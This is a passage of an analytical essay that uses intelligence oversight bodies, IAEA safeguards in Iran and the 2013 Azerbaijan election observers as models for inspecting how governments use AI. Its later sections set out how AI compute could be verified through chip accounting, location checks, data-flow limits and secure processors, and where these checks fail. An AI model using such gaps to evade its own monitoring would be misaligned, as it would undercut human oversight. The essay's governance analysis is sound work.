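Norway has also tried to ensure that someone argues against secret surveillance, which usually goes unopposed. When the domestic security service, the PST, asks a court for permission to bug or search someone secretly, the court appoints a lawyer to represent that person without contacting them. The EOS Committee reviewed a set of these cases and found that the lawyers had no objection in 84% of them. The lawyers appealed very few decisions and never won. The PST's requests may be careful, but a lawyer who cannot speak to the client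 also has little to argue with. A lawyer appointed in the same way for someone flagged by an AI system would have the same difficulty.

### Who decides who may inspect

Election missions choose their own observers and refuse nondisclosure agreements. With cleared inspectors, the state decides who is fit to see secret material, and the inspectors accept a duty of secrecy before they see any of it.

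Norway's parliament elects the EOS Committee, but its members and staff must hold the highest national and NATO security clearances. In the Netherlands, the AIVD screens people for civilian posts that involve state secrets, so it may vet people who go on to inspect it. The anti-torture committee, the CPT, keeps its findings confidential, but a government cannot turn away its members.

This power can matter even if a government does not abuse it. The EOS Committee, which also oversees Norway's clearance authorities, describes long waits and poor coordination. It has criticised the armed forces' security department for being slow to handle cases involving people with ties to other countries. Many of the engineers who could examine an advanced AI system were born abroad or have worked there, so these delays would affect an AI inspectorate more than most employers. Candidates who already have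 a clearance will often have got it by working for the services or their contractors.

The pool of independent experts can be very small. Olav Lysne, the computer scientist on the EOS Committee, previously chaired the expert panel that proposed the cable collection system he now helps to oversee. There is no sign that this made him lenient, and the view that subject lines are content came from his panel. The politicians also come from a small circle. The committee's chair left in February 2025 to become justice minister, which made her responsible for the PST. Her successor and the deputy chair are both former defence ministers who were once responsible for the NIS.

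A president can also revoke a clearance. In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of several former officials and lawyers who had opposed him. An inspector who needs a clearance to work therefore has a reason to be cautious, even if the president never mentions revoking it.

AI inspectors would realistically need clearances, but the law could limit how governments use them. It could require the clearance authority to decide within a fixed time and give its reasons to a court, which could overrule it. It could also require inspectors to keep the details of a system secret but let them report that someone had refused to show it to them. Election observers could accept something close to that last rule, since they mainly fear having to stay silent about obstruction.

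### A secret report and a public one

Two-tier reporting is meant to keep the public's trust despite this secrecy, but recent reports differ greatly in how much they give the public.

| Report | What the public received | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Maven evaluation, 2026 | The title, the date and the number of recommendations | Everything else |
| CTIVD report 80, on the AIVD's treatment of one man, 2025 | The subject and the date | The findings and conclusions |
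| CTIVD report 81, on the AIVD and leaked secrets, 2025 | A full report with three findings of unlawful conduct | An annex and the government's reply to it |
| EOS special report on subject lines, 2025 | The committee's criticism and the NIS's reply | Anything the NIS decided to classify |
| CTIVD report 84, on bulk datasets, 2026 | The whole report | Nothing |

The CTIVD states near the start of report 84 that no secret version exists. Saying this takes almost no effort, and it stops readers from wondering whether the worst findings are in a secret annex.

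The last two reports in the table show that inspectors can say a good deal about secret systems without helping an enemy. A foreign spy would seldom gain much from learning whether a service deleted data on time or let the wrong people open it, but would gain a lot from learning how well a targeting system recognises a disguised missile launcher. Two-tier reporting should therefore work better for checking whether a state abuses AI against its own citizens than for checking how reliable its weapons are.

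Inspection can also reassure people. The CTIVD investigated whether the Dutch intelligence services had spied on critics of the government's coronavirus policies, and reported in February 2026 that criticism alone had never been the reason for an investigation. Readers could not check the files, so whether they believed the finding depended on how much they trusted the CTIVD.

That reputation is hard to keep if the public part is too vague. In 2016 the EOS Committee reported on the NIS's collection of communications data. According to NewsinEnglish.no, the lawyer Jon Wessel-Aas later complained that the public had got only "cryptic hints" from the report. The inspectors had been right to raise the subject, but Norwegians learned more about it when the broadcaster NRK reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NIS had for years stored data on their communications with other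 countries.

The committee may not have been able to be clearer. In Norway, whoever issues information decides whether it is secret, and the committee has to accept that decision. It sends the services the relevant passages of its reports before publication. People who complain to it about surveillance can learn only whether there were grounds for criticism. After Russia imprisoned Frode Berg, a retired Norwegian border inspector who had run errands for the NIS, the committee wrote a report on the case. NewsinEnglish.no reported that neither Berg nor his lawyer was allowed to see it.

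It also matters who reads the secret version. In the Netherlands, the readers are members of the CIVD, a parliamentary committee that scrutinises the classified side of intelligence policy. When the CTIVD published report 81, the Dutch government (2025) sent the CIVD the secret annex and its own secret reply. Committee members can press a minister in private about what they read, but they cannot raise it in open debate. They also may not want to if their party is in government. Geert Wilders, who signed the CIVD's *Report by the Committee for the Intelligence and Security Services* (2025) as chair that May, belonged to the largest party in the governing coalition at the time. If the full report on a misused AI system goes to a committee like this, at least one opposition member should be able to force a hearing.

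### Dismissing the inspectors

A government can sometimes sack its own inspectors, which it cannot do to election observers from another country. The Trump administration sacked many of its inspectors in January 2025.

On 24 January President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given proper notice and dismissed them again a month later.

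The Pentagon inspector general's office issued the Maven evaluation about a year after Storch's dismissal, which had shown that the president could remove the head of the office without following the law. The evaluation may have been as tough as anything Storch would have signed, but it is secret. Secrecy and insecure jobs are each a problem for a monitor, and they are considerably worse together because outsiders who can't read a report have to judge it by the independence of the people who wrote it.

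The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost even more. Its members hold clearances and review how US counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. In 2014 the board showed how well two-tier reporting can work when it publicly concluded that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In late January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one member, who could not open a new investigation or issue a report in the board's name.

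Two of the three sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order that summer. The Supreme Court had by then let Trump keep members of two other independent agencies out of their jobs while their cases continued. The dispute is partly constitutional, since many conservative lawyers think a president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power. On that view, no statute can fully protect a monitor inside the executive branch.

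The Norwegian and Dutch bodies are better protected from this kind of dismissal. Norway's parliament, rather than its government, chooses the EOS Committee. But governments can also weaken a monitor in less visible ways, even unintentionally, as the CTIVD's long wait for office space shows. The Dutch government also plans to merge the TIB and the CTIVD into one body under the new intelligence law. Bits of Freedom warned that the services want weaker oversight, and the CTIVD has asked for the new body to have enough staff, money and powers.

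The TIB's refusal to approve operations that nobody could supervise suggests a better defence than a lawsuit. A law could forbid an agency to deploy new high-risk AI systems while its oversight body lacked a quorum or the staff to inspect them. Removing the inspectors would then block systems the government wanted. The law would need an exception for wartime emergencies, with a short time limit, and a government could abuse it. A hostile legislature could also block new systems by refusing to confirm any inspectors, so the law should let existing inspectors stay until their successors take office.

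## Nuclear safeguards in Iran: continuous monitoring and its limits for AI

Election observers can go home between elections because the way a country votes rarely changes much from one to the next. AI changes far more quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

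If that pace held for the two years between American federal elections, the arithmetic would be:

24 months / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

By the second election, models could complete tasks about a hundred times as long as they could at the first. Task length would have grown about fourfold in the seven and a half months that ODIHR took to publish its final report on Hungary, and a thousandfold in the three years that the anti-torture committee (CPT) typically leaves between visits to Germany.

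The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which varies with the period measured. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 197 days over its whole record, but 131 days from 2023 onwards.

| Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|
| 197 days (whole record) | 13-fold |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 48-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 100-fold |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error of up to 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time could put two-year growth between 67-fold and 170-fold.

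The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues and that success on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, carries over to other work. The second assumption is doubtful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated task lengths with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those OpenAI reported for its own work and 41 times those Google reported.

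A task a hundred times as long does not need a model a hundred times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A government's power also depends on the systems it connects a model to, which METR does not measure.

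Even the slowest pace estimated in the table is too fast for a monitor that visits every two years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the best-known monitor that keeps watching between visits, and governments have tested it hardest in Iran.

### How inspectors keep count of uranium

The IAEA checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA inspections, which is another form of standing consent. They declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations by weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples.

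For each part of a plant, inspectors do a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a storage facility starts the month with 400 kg of enriched uranium, receives 30 kg and sends out 10 kg. It should then hold 420 kg. If inspectors find 418 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks inside pipes, but a gap larger than the expected measurement error needs an explanation.

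The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for one bomb when it is in highly enriched uranium. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains that much. Iran's last known stock was 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

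Inspectors put seals on containers and valves to show whether anyone has opened them, and they install cameras that keep recording after they leave. If the seal is intact and the footage shows that nobody touched the container, inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of weighing everything again. They use the term "continuity of knowledge" for this unbroken record of what happened to an item between inspections.

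If the record is interrupted, inspectors can restore it for a container of uranium by finding and remeasuring the container, but they cannot do that for something they never saw.

### Iran from 2015 to 2026

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It accepted much more monitoring than the Non-Proliferation Treaty required. Inspectors could visit its main enrichment plant daily on request. They also monitored the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. This would have made it hard for Iran to build extra centrifuges for a secret plant.

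President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped most of the extra monitoring. The cameras kept running for a while, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras.

Inspectors could still weigh Iran's uranium because its older safeguards agreement required Iran to allow it, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made. Putting the cameras back could not show them what had left the workshops while nobody was filming.

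On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel started bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit, and the visit never happened. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

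The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June 2026 the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites and peace talks were deadlocked.

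### What inspectors could no longer say

| Question | Before the June 2025 attacks | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much highly enriched uranium does Iran have? | 440.9 kg, enriched to as much as 60% | Unknown. 440.9 kg is the last known figure |
| Where is it? | At sites that inspectors visited | Grossi said in March that much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan, but nobody from the IAEA has checked |
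| What is at the new Isfahan plant? | Inspectors were about to find out | They know neither its exact location nor whether it holds nuclear material |
| What is happening at the Bushehr power plant? | Inspectors visited | Inspectors visited in September |

The IAEA has not accused Iran of using this time to build a bomb. But the main purpose of its inspections is to give other governments evidence that a country isn't building one, and it can no longer do that for Iran. In a joint statement in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium "for a year and a half", according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

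Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to account for all the uranium, because the bombing may have buried or scattered some of it. If they returned and found 42 kg less than before, they would have to decide whether the missing material was under the rubble or in a hidden workshop, without the cameras that could have shown them which.

Bushehr, the only site they inspected, was undamaged and uses Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%. A government that runs AI could similarly give inspectors complete access to its least sensitive systems, such as the tax office's chatbot, while keeping them away from the software that tracks protesters. The annual total of inspections would still look adequate.

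Iran justifies its refusal by arguing that whatever inspectors learn could guide the next attack, because the IAEA reports to a board of 35 countries that includes the United States. It also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of threatened or attacked sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes (Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026)). Eslami said this was a wartime security measure and had nothing to do with secrecy (Rahman's *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* (2026)).

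The fear of attack is reasonable, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an attacker choose targets. But a government that had moved the uranium to build a bomb would give the same reason, so outsiders can infer little from the refusal. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Unlike Russia, which renounced its obligations when it left the torture convention, Iran has not renounced this one. It says it will resume full safeguards when legal and practical conditions allow.

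Inspections of military AI could stop for the same reason, since data centres are also targets. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the possibility that countries afraid of American AI might attack to prevent the United States from gaining a decisive lead. Inspections might calm such a country by showing that the United States was not close to a decisive lead. If they showed that it was close, the inspectors' report might help the country decide when and where to strike.

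The IAEA has suggested that Iran start with "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. For AI, it would be better to agree on such steps in advance. A treaty could keep inspectors away from military sites during a war, while sealed recorders keep running and a neutral country holds the encrypted recordings until the fighting ends. That would not have satisfied Iran, which wanted the attacks condemned, but it would prevent a gap in the record when inspectors have to leave.

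### Managed access

Managed access, which keeps unrelated secrets hidden during an inspection, can be as simple as the CPT meeting a detainee outside a secret building. Nuclear inspectors have a more developed version under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have added to their basic safeguards. A government can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons, but the restrictions must not prevent the IAEA from establishing that there is no undeclared nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists methods governments can use during a surprise inspection, such as removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and letting inspectors choose a limited number of rooms at random to inspect.

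How much of an inspection a government may carry out itself is often controversial. In September 2015 the IAEA wanted samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past work on nuclear weapons. Iranian staff collected the samples while the IAEA monitored them by camera. Critics compared this to letting a suspect gather the evidence. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said the agency had ensured the samples were authentic. They contained two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, which was too little to prove anything.

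The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a government log off its computers before inspectors come in. Inspectors can still look for nerve gas when the computers are logged off, but inspectors examining an AI system would see only idle machines. Managed access to AI would instead have to hide the surroundings and open up part of the system.

METR has tried something like this at a company. Anthropic gave METR deep access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help rival developers. But METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and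 it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

Readers of the assessment still have to take some of it on trust, but they know how much, which is more than the public learned from the Pentagon's secret evaluation of Maven. METR was also there because Anthropic agreed, so a company with something to hide could have declined or asked a more pliable evaluator.

A technical form of managed access would rely less on trust. It would use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip that runs only code both sides have approved. An inspector could test a model and get the result without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to the government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected minimal versions soon but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand tampering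 by a well-funded government.

### Counting something that can be copied

The IAEA's accounting works because taking 42 kg of uranium from a store leaves 42 kg less in it. Copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, so the same kind of accounting would show nothing missing after a theft or a secret transfer.

Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send that in less than 15 minutes. Inspectors could seal the computer that held a model and still not know how many copies were running elsewhere.

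The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the chips that train and run the models. They are expensive and specialised, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that relies on these features of chips. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 calculations and require permission for runs between 10^22 and that limit. For comparison, the paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations.

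Governments would also have to bring any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. If each H100 does roughly 5 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, 16 of them would reach 10^22 calculations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. So a hidden group of 16 H100s could train a small model without permission, but not one anywhere near the frontier.

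Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one. Sixteen H100s have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for DeepSeek-R1. If they could produce 5,000 words or word fragments per second, and the model used 1,000 of these to assess each person, it could give a threat score to all 40,000 residents in the earlier hypothetical about an intelligence service in a little over two hours. The draft treaty's limit may be sensible for its purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. A treaty against secret political surveillance could not safely exempt 16 chips, and inspectors might not be able to find them.

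### Checking what the chips do

A count of chips gives an upper limit on the computing a government could have done. To find out how much it did and for what purpose, inspectors would need to account for hours of chip time much as the IAEA accounts for kilograms of nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. A data centre would keep a register of its work, inspectors would verify as much of it as they could, and the operator would have to show that the remaining chip time was not enough for a forbidden training run.

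Even a small share of unverified chip time can matter. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors verified 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 would be enough for 6.5 × 10^23 calculations on chips as fast as those in the previous example. That is almost two-thirds of the draft treaty's limit, so the government could cross it within two months.

Scher and Thiergart assess several ways of checking where chips are and what they do:

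| Method | What it could show | How ready it was |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have not left the building | Could start immediately, given access |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new or modified chips, with better security |
| Inspectors run part of the declared work again | The register is accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
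| Limits on data flowing in and out | A group of chips cannot join a large training run | Needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | The chip is doing the work its owner declared | One design could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years |

The location check would time a chip's signed reply to a server. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds must be from a chip less than 1,500 km away. This might suit a government that fears attack, because it reveals the chip's region but not the building. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake its location.

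The limits on data flow would slow the connections between groups of chips, which would block most large training runs but leave ordinary use almost unaffected. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas a finished model only has to receive questions and send back answers. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to anything else.

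That is a clever way to prevent a secret training run, but it does not prevent surveillance or targeting, which mostly use models that are already trained. An intelligence service could keep scoring residents despite the slow connection.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. But they also say that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research before use. Ben Harack and colleagues are a little more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They expect that governments could have a robust system within a few years if the most important ones made a serious effort. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn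 that better training methods could undermine it and accept that the political will is missing.

These estimates are for agreements between governments, mainly the United States and China, that want to limit each other's AI. Each would have a strong interest in catching the other cheating. It is less clear which government would pay for the same monitoring to protect another country's citizens from their own police.

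### Who gives the orders

Suppose everything in the table worked, and a defence ministry had 50,000 declared chips, each with a seal and a secure processor. The ministry's armed drones could attack only if both the defence minister and a general approved. If the president's office then changed a settings file so that the president's approval was enough, the number of chips and the electricity they use would stay the same. The inspectors' instruments would show nothing unusual, even though one person had taken control of the drones.

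Uranium enriched to 60% has few civilian uses, so the amount is alarming whoever controls it, and the IAEA does not need to know who could order a bomb. AI chips have many harmless uses, so the amount of computing power is a much poorer guide to what a government intends.

Intentions can also change once a government has the means. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. A state may sincerely promise not to use powerful AI against others, but then its leaders may change, or may want more once they can get it. Patell and Guest discuss American promises to foreign rivals, but promises to a country's own citizens have the same weakness. An inspection that finds responsible officials in charge of a system is evidence about those officials, and may be worthless once they are replaced.

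Chip monitoring would still be valuable against one of the risk factors that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, a small group's exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's. A secret project to train such a model would probably need thousands of chips for months. Inspectors who tracked chips from the factory would have a reasonable chance of noticing that they had disappeared, or that a ministry could not explain how it was using them. The inspectors would then know where to ask questions, even if they could not tell from the chips who was using the model.

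To learn who commands a system, inspectors would have to see its permissions and logs and interview the people who run it. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and point out that these methods can test claims about almost anything, including how an organisation develops its models. They also need no new chips. Comparing daily hashes of the settings file would have revealed Tuesday's change.

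The body that collected all this would be powerful. In the draft treaty, a council whose only initial members are the United States and China governs the agreement, and intelligence agencies help find hidden chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues chose this arrangement because no agreement could work without those two countries. They acknowledge that the treaty creates some new routes to authoritarian rule, but they think there would be more without it. For a monitor of state AI power, this arrangement would be a serious flaw, because the two governments that most need watching would be in charge of the inspectors.

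## Azerbaijan 2013: how observers are captured

A government can influence observers without formal control over them. Azerbaijan held a presidential election on 9 October 2013, and the next day two groups of European observers held separate press conferences in Baku. One described serious problems at every stage of election day, and the other congratulated the country on a fair vote. A corruption inquiry later found that the leader of one of the favourable delegations had failed to declare a conflict of interest.

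### Two verdicts on one vote

ODIHR opened its mission on 28 August with 13 experts and 30 long-term observers. On election day, its observers and a delegation from the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly visited 1,163 of the 5,454 polling stations, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *Republic of Azerbaijan, Presidential Election, 9 October 2013* (2013). They watched the count at 105 stations and rated 58% of those counts bad or very bad, a share that ODIHR called unprecedented. In 14 counts, they reported manipulation of voter lists, results or result forms, including votes moved from one candidate to another. In 15 counts, officials had signed the result form before there was a result. Observers also reported clear signs of ballot-box stuffing at 39 polling stations during voting, and 23 more cases during the count.

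The favourable statement came from delegations of the European Parliament and of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members sit in their national parliaments. They said they had seen a "free, fair and transparent" process around election day. The PACE delegation was in Baku for four days. In *Observation of the presidential election in Azerbaijan (9 October 2013)*, the delegation's chair, the British MP Walter (2013), criticised restrictions on the media and the opposition but concluded that the result, 84.5% for President Ilham Aliyev, should be seen as reflecting the will of the people.

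PACE had 18 teams observing on election day. If each watched one count, and 58% of counts were bad, about ten teams should have seen a bad one, though counts around Baku may have gone better than elsewhere. Walter's report does mention counts that broke the rules, and a result form with 100% of the votes for Aliyev, which officials said came from a military unit. So the two groups seem to have disagreed more about how much the problems mattered than about what had happened. One member of the PACE delegation refused to support the report because it left out so many of the problems, and the assembly's leadership adopted it by a very narrow majority.

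In evidence to the Independent Investigation Body (2018), which PACE later set up to look into corruption, Walter pointed out that ODIHR had found ballot stuffing at only 3.2% of the polling stations it visited. Pino Arlacchi, who led the European Parliament's delegation, had also cited 0.7%, which is the same cases divided by all the polling stations in the country, including those ODIHR had not visited. Even 3.2% is a minimum, since each pair of observers visited about seven stations and saw only part of the day at each. Neither figure covers the count, where ODIHR found the worst problems.

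The parliamentarians had better arguments than these. They had fought elections themselves, and they complained that some of ODIHR's observers had come almost straight from university. ODIHR had also shown them a critical draft before anyone had voted. But most of the campaigning was over by then, so ODIHR could reasonably draft the part about the campaign.

Some parliamentarians also feared that harsh criticism would drive Azerbaijan out of the Council of Europe. The fear had some basis. IWPR's *OSCE Faces Fury for Calling Azeri Polls "Flawed"* reports that, after ODIHR's findings came out, a presidential adviser said Azerbaijan might review its membership of the OSCE. The risk of withdrawal may be a reason for tact in later negotiations, but it is a poor reason to describe the vote count more favorably.

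### What the inquiry proved about 2013

The Investigation Body, made up of three former judges, looked into claims that Azerbaijan had bought influence in PACE with money and gifts, which campaigners called "caviar diplomacy". The judges depended on witnesses' cooperation, and several important ones refused or failed to appear. Their findings vary widely in how firm they are and how they relate to the 2013 election.

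| Finding | How firm | Connection with the 2013 observation |
|---|---|---|
| Walter had an undeclared conflict of interest | Established | Direct, since he led the PACE delegation |
| Five former PACE members lobbied for Azerbaijan while enjoying the privileges of honorary members | Established | None shown with PACE's verdict, though two of them had links to private observer groups |
| Luca Volontè, an Italian politician, engaged in corrupt activity | "Substantial grounds" to believe it. An Italian criminal case was still open in 2018 | None shown. It concerned a vote in January 2013 on a report about political prisoners |
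| Pedro Agramunt, a Spanish politician, was party to corrupt activity | "Strong suspicion" | None shown. He joined PACE's pre-election visit to Baku, but the suspicion concerned how he came to lead a political group |
| Other members of Walter's delegation acted improperly | Not established | Suspicion only |

The conflict of interest went back to 2011, when Walter's wife led a British trade mission to Azerbaijan. At her request, Walter approached the head of Azerbaijan's delegation to PACE, who suggested that more senior officials would meet the group if Walter came too. Walter joined the trip. The Investigation Body also counted his family ties to Turkey as part of the conflict, because Turkey regards Azerbaijan as a brother nation. Walter rejected this, saying it was like telling a Frenchman to have no opinions about Wallonia. The trade mission is a much stronger ground for finding a conflict,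 since having a Turkish wife is poor evidence of how someone will judge an Azerbaijani vote count.

The judges did not find that anyone had paid Walter. He told them he had turned down a private jet to meet Aliyev on holiday in Sardinia. The judges also declined to decide whether his delegation's report was accurate, and held that disagreeing with ODIHR was not misconduct in itself. Azerbaijan rejected the inquiry's findings altogether, and the head of its delegation to PACE spoke of a "hunt", OC Media reported.

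### Friendly observer groups

*Disgraced*, a report by the Berlin think tank ESI, says that only ODIHR employed long-term observers. ESI's representative told the inquiry that 41 missions had observed the election and that all except ODIHR's had found no particular problem.

Stef Goris, a former PACE member, ran one of the private missions, which took serving and former politicians to Azerbaijan. A press article quoted him as acknowledging that an organisation run by Eduard Lintner, another former member, had paid for the mission's flights and hotels in 2013. The Investigation Body found that Lintner received about €800,000 from Azerbaijan between 2012 and 2014. Goris denied that his group had received any payment and described it as strictly neutral, but would not give the inquiry a list of its observers.

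Political scientists call observer groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud "zombie" monitors. In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) collected data on 141 observer groups at 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, excluding elections in long-established rich democracies. Low-quality groups were present at about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. Some of these groups praise an election before the polls close.

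Bush and colleagues found that a country's ties to Russia predicted whether it hosted low-quality observer groups better than its level of democracy did. In their model, a country that exports nothing to Russia has a 42% chance of hosting such a group, and a country that sends a quarter of its exports there has a 60% chance. They found only limited support for the more obvious explanation, that governments that cheat invite friendly observers to reassure voters, because a country's level of democracy did not consistently predict whether these groups came.

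Their explanation is that Russia began promoting these groups in the early 2000s, when critical reports by ODIHR and others threatened governments in the region. Russia's partners can get such observers easily, and may invite them to please Moscow or because they have seen the practice work elsewhere. Regional organisations of mostly authoritarian states also encourage their members to host each other's observers. The data cannot separate pressure from imitation, and a correlation with trade does not prove that Russia caused any particular invitation.

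Friendly observers can help a government without convincing everyone. Bush and colleagues cite research by Morrison and others showing that protests after a flawed election are less likely when observers disagree than when they all criticise it.

Bush and colleagues identified low-quality groups mainly by checking whether a group had signed the Declaration of Principles. Their alternative test was whether more than half of a group's final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. The second test would be no use for judging monitors of secret AI, who often cannot publish even a thorough report. Neither test would have given any warning about the 2013 statement, because PACE and the European Parliament both count as high-quality observers in this data.

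Respected organisations also have biases. *D-Minus Elections* (Kelley 2009) examines why they sometimes endorse highly flawed elections when their influence rests on their credibility. It finds that their verdicts also reflect the interests of their member states and donors, and concerns such as avoiding violence and encouraging democracy. *Election Observers and Their Biases* (Kelley 2010) uses case studies and a global dataset to show that observers' assessments are more political than their designers intended.

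PACE's majority fits this pattern even if no member was bribed. Its members described their approach as "constructive criticism", meant to maintain dialogue with Azerbaijan. An AI inspector who needs a ministry's cooperation for next month's visit would have a similar reason to soften criticism.

### What the usual defences would have caught

Funding rules would have caught some of the private missions only if someone had traced the money. If asked for its funders under the Declaration of Principles, Goris's group could have named Lintner's organisation, which was not a government. Lintner's money had come through shell companies in Britain, so a useful rule would have to cover the funder's own sources of money. It should also cover donors with no link to the host. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, independence from donors matters as much as independence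 from local parties. Such rules would not have changed PACE's statement, because the inquiry did not find that Azerbaijan had paid for the delegation.

PACE already required its observers to declare conflicts of interest, but Walter declared none and nobody checked. If PACE had asked him directly about past trips and compared his answer with public records, it could have discovered the 2011 trade mission before the election instead of years afterwards. Replacing Walter might not have changed the verdict, though, since most of his delegation agreed with him. Members also rarely declared gifts. PACE had received only six gift declarations by 2018, three of them on the same day for gifts too small to need declaring.

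A published method would probably have helped most. If PACE had used a common questionnaire and published the answers, readers could have seen how many counts its 18 teams watched and how many went badly, and judged whether "fair" was a reasonable summary. ODIHR had a weakness here too, as Arlacchi complained that it had not defined "bad or very bad". But it did report specific faults, such as forms signed too early, so readers did not have to rely on the ratings.

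The code of conduct exposed no misconduct at the time. PACE, the European Parliament and ODIHR had all endorsed the Declaration of Principles, which comes with a code for observers, but the ACE Project notes that new endorsers go through no vetting or trial period. PACE's own code at least gave the 2018 inquiry a standard to apply. Codes can also do harm. During a later election in Azerbaijan, two PACE observers secretly met about thirty activists and relatives of imprisoned dissidents. The Investigation Body considered these meetings incompatible with neutrality, although it accepted that private meetings with the authorities could be proper. A similar rule for AI inspectors could stop them from meeting privately with an engineer who is afraid to speak openly.

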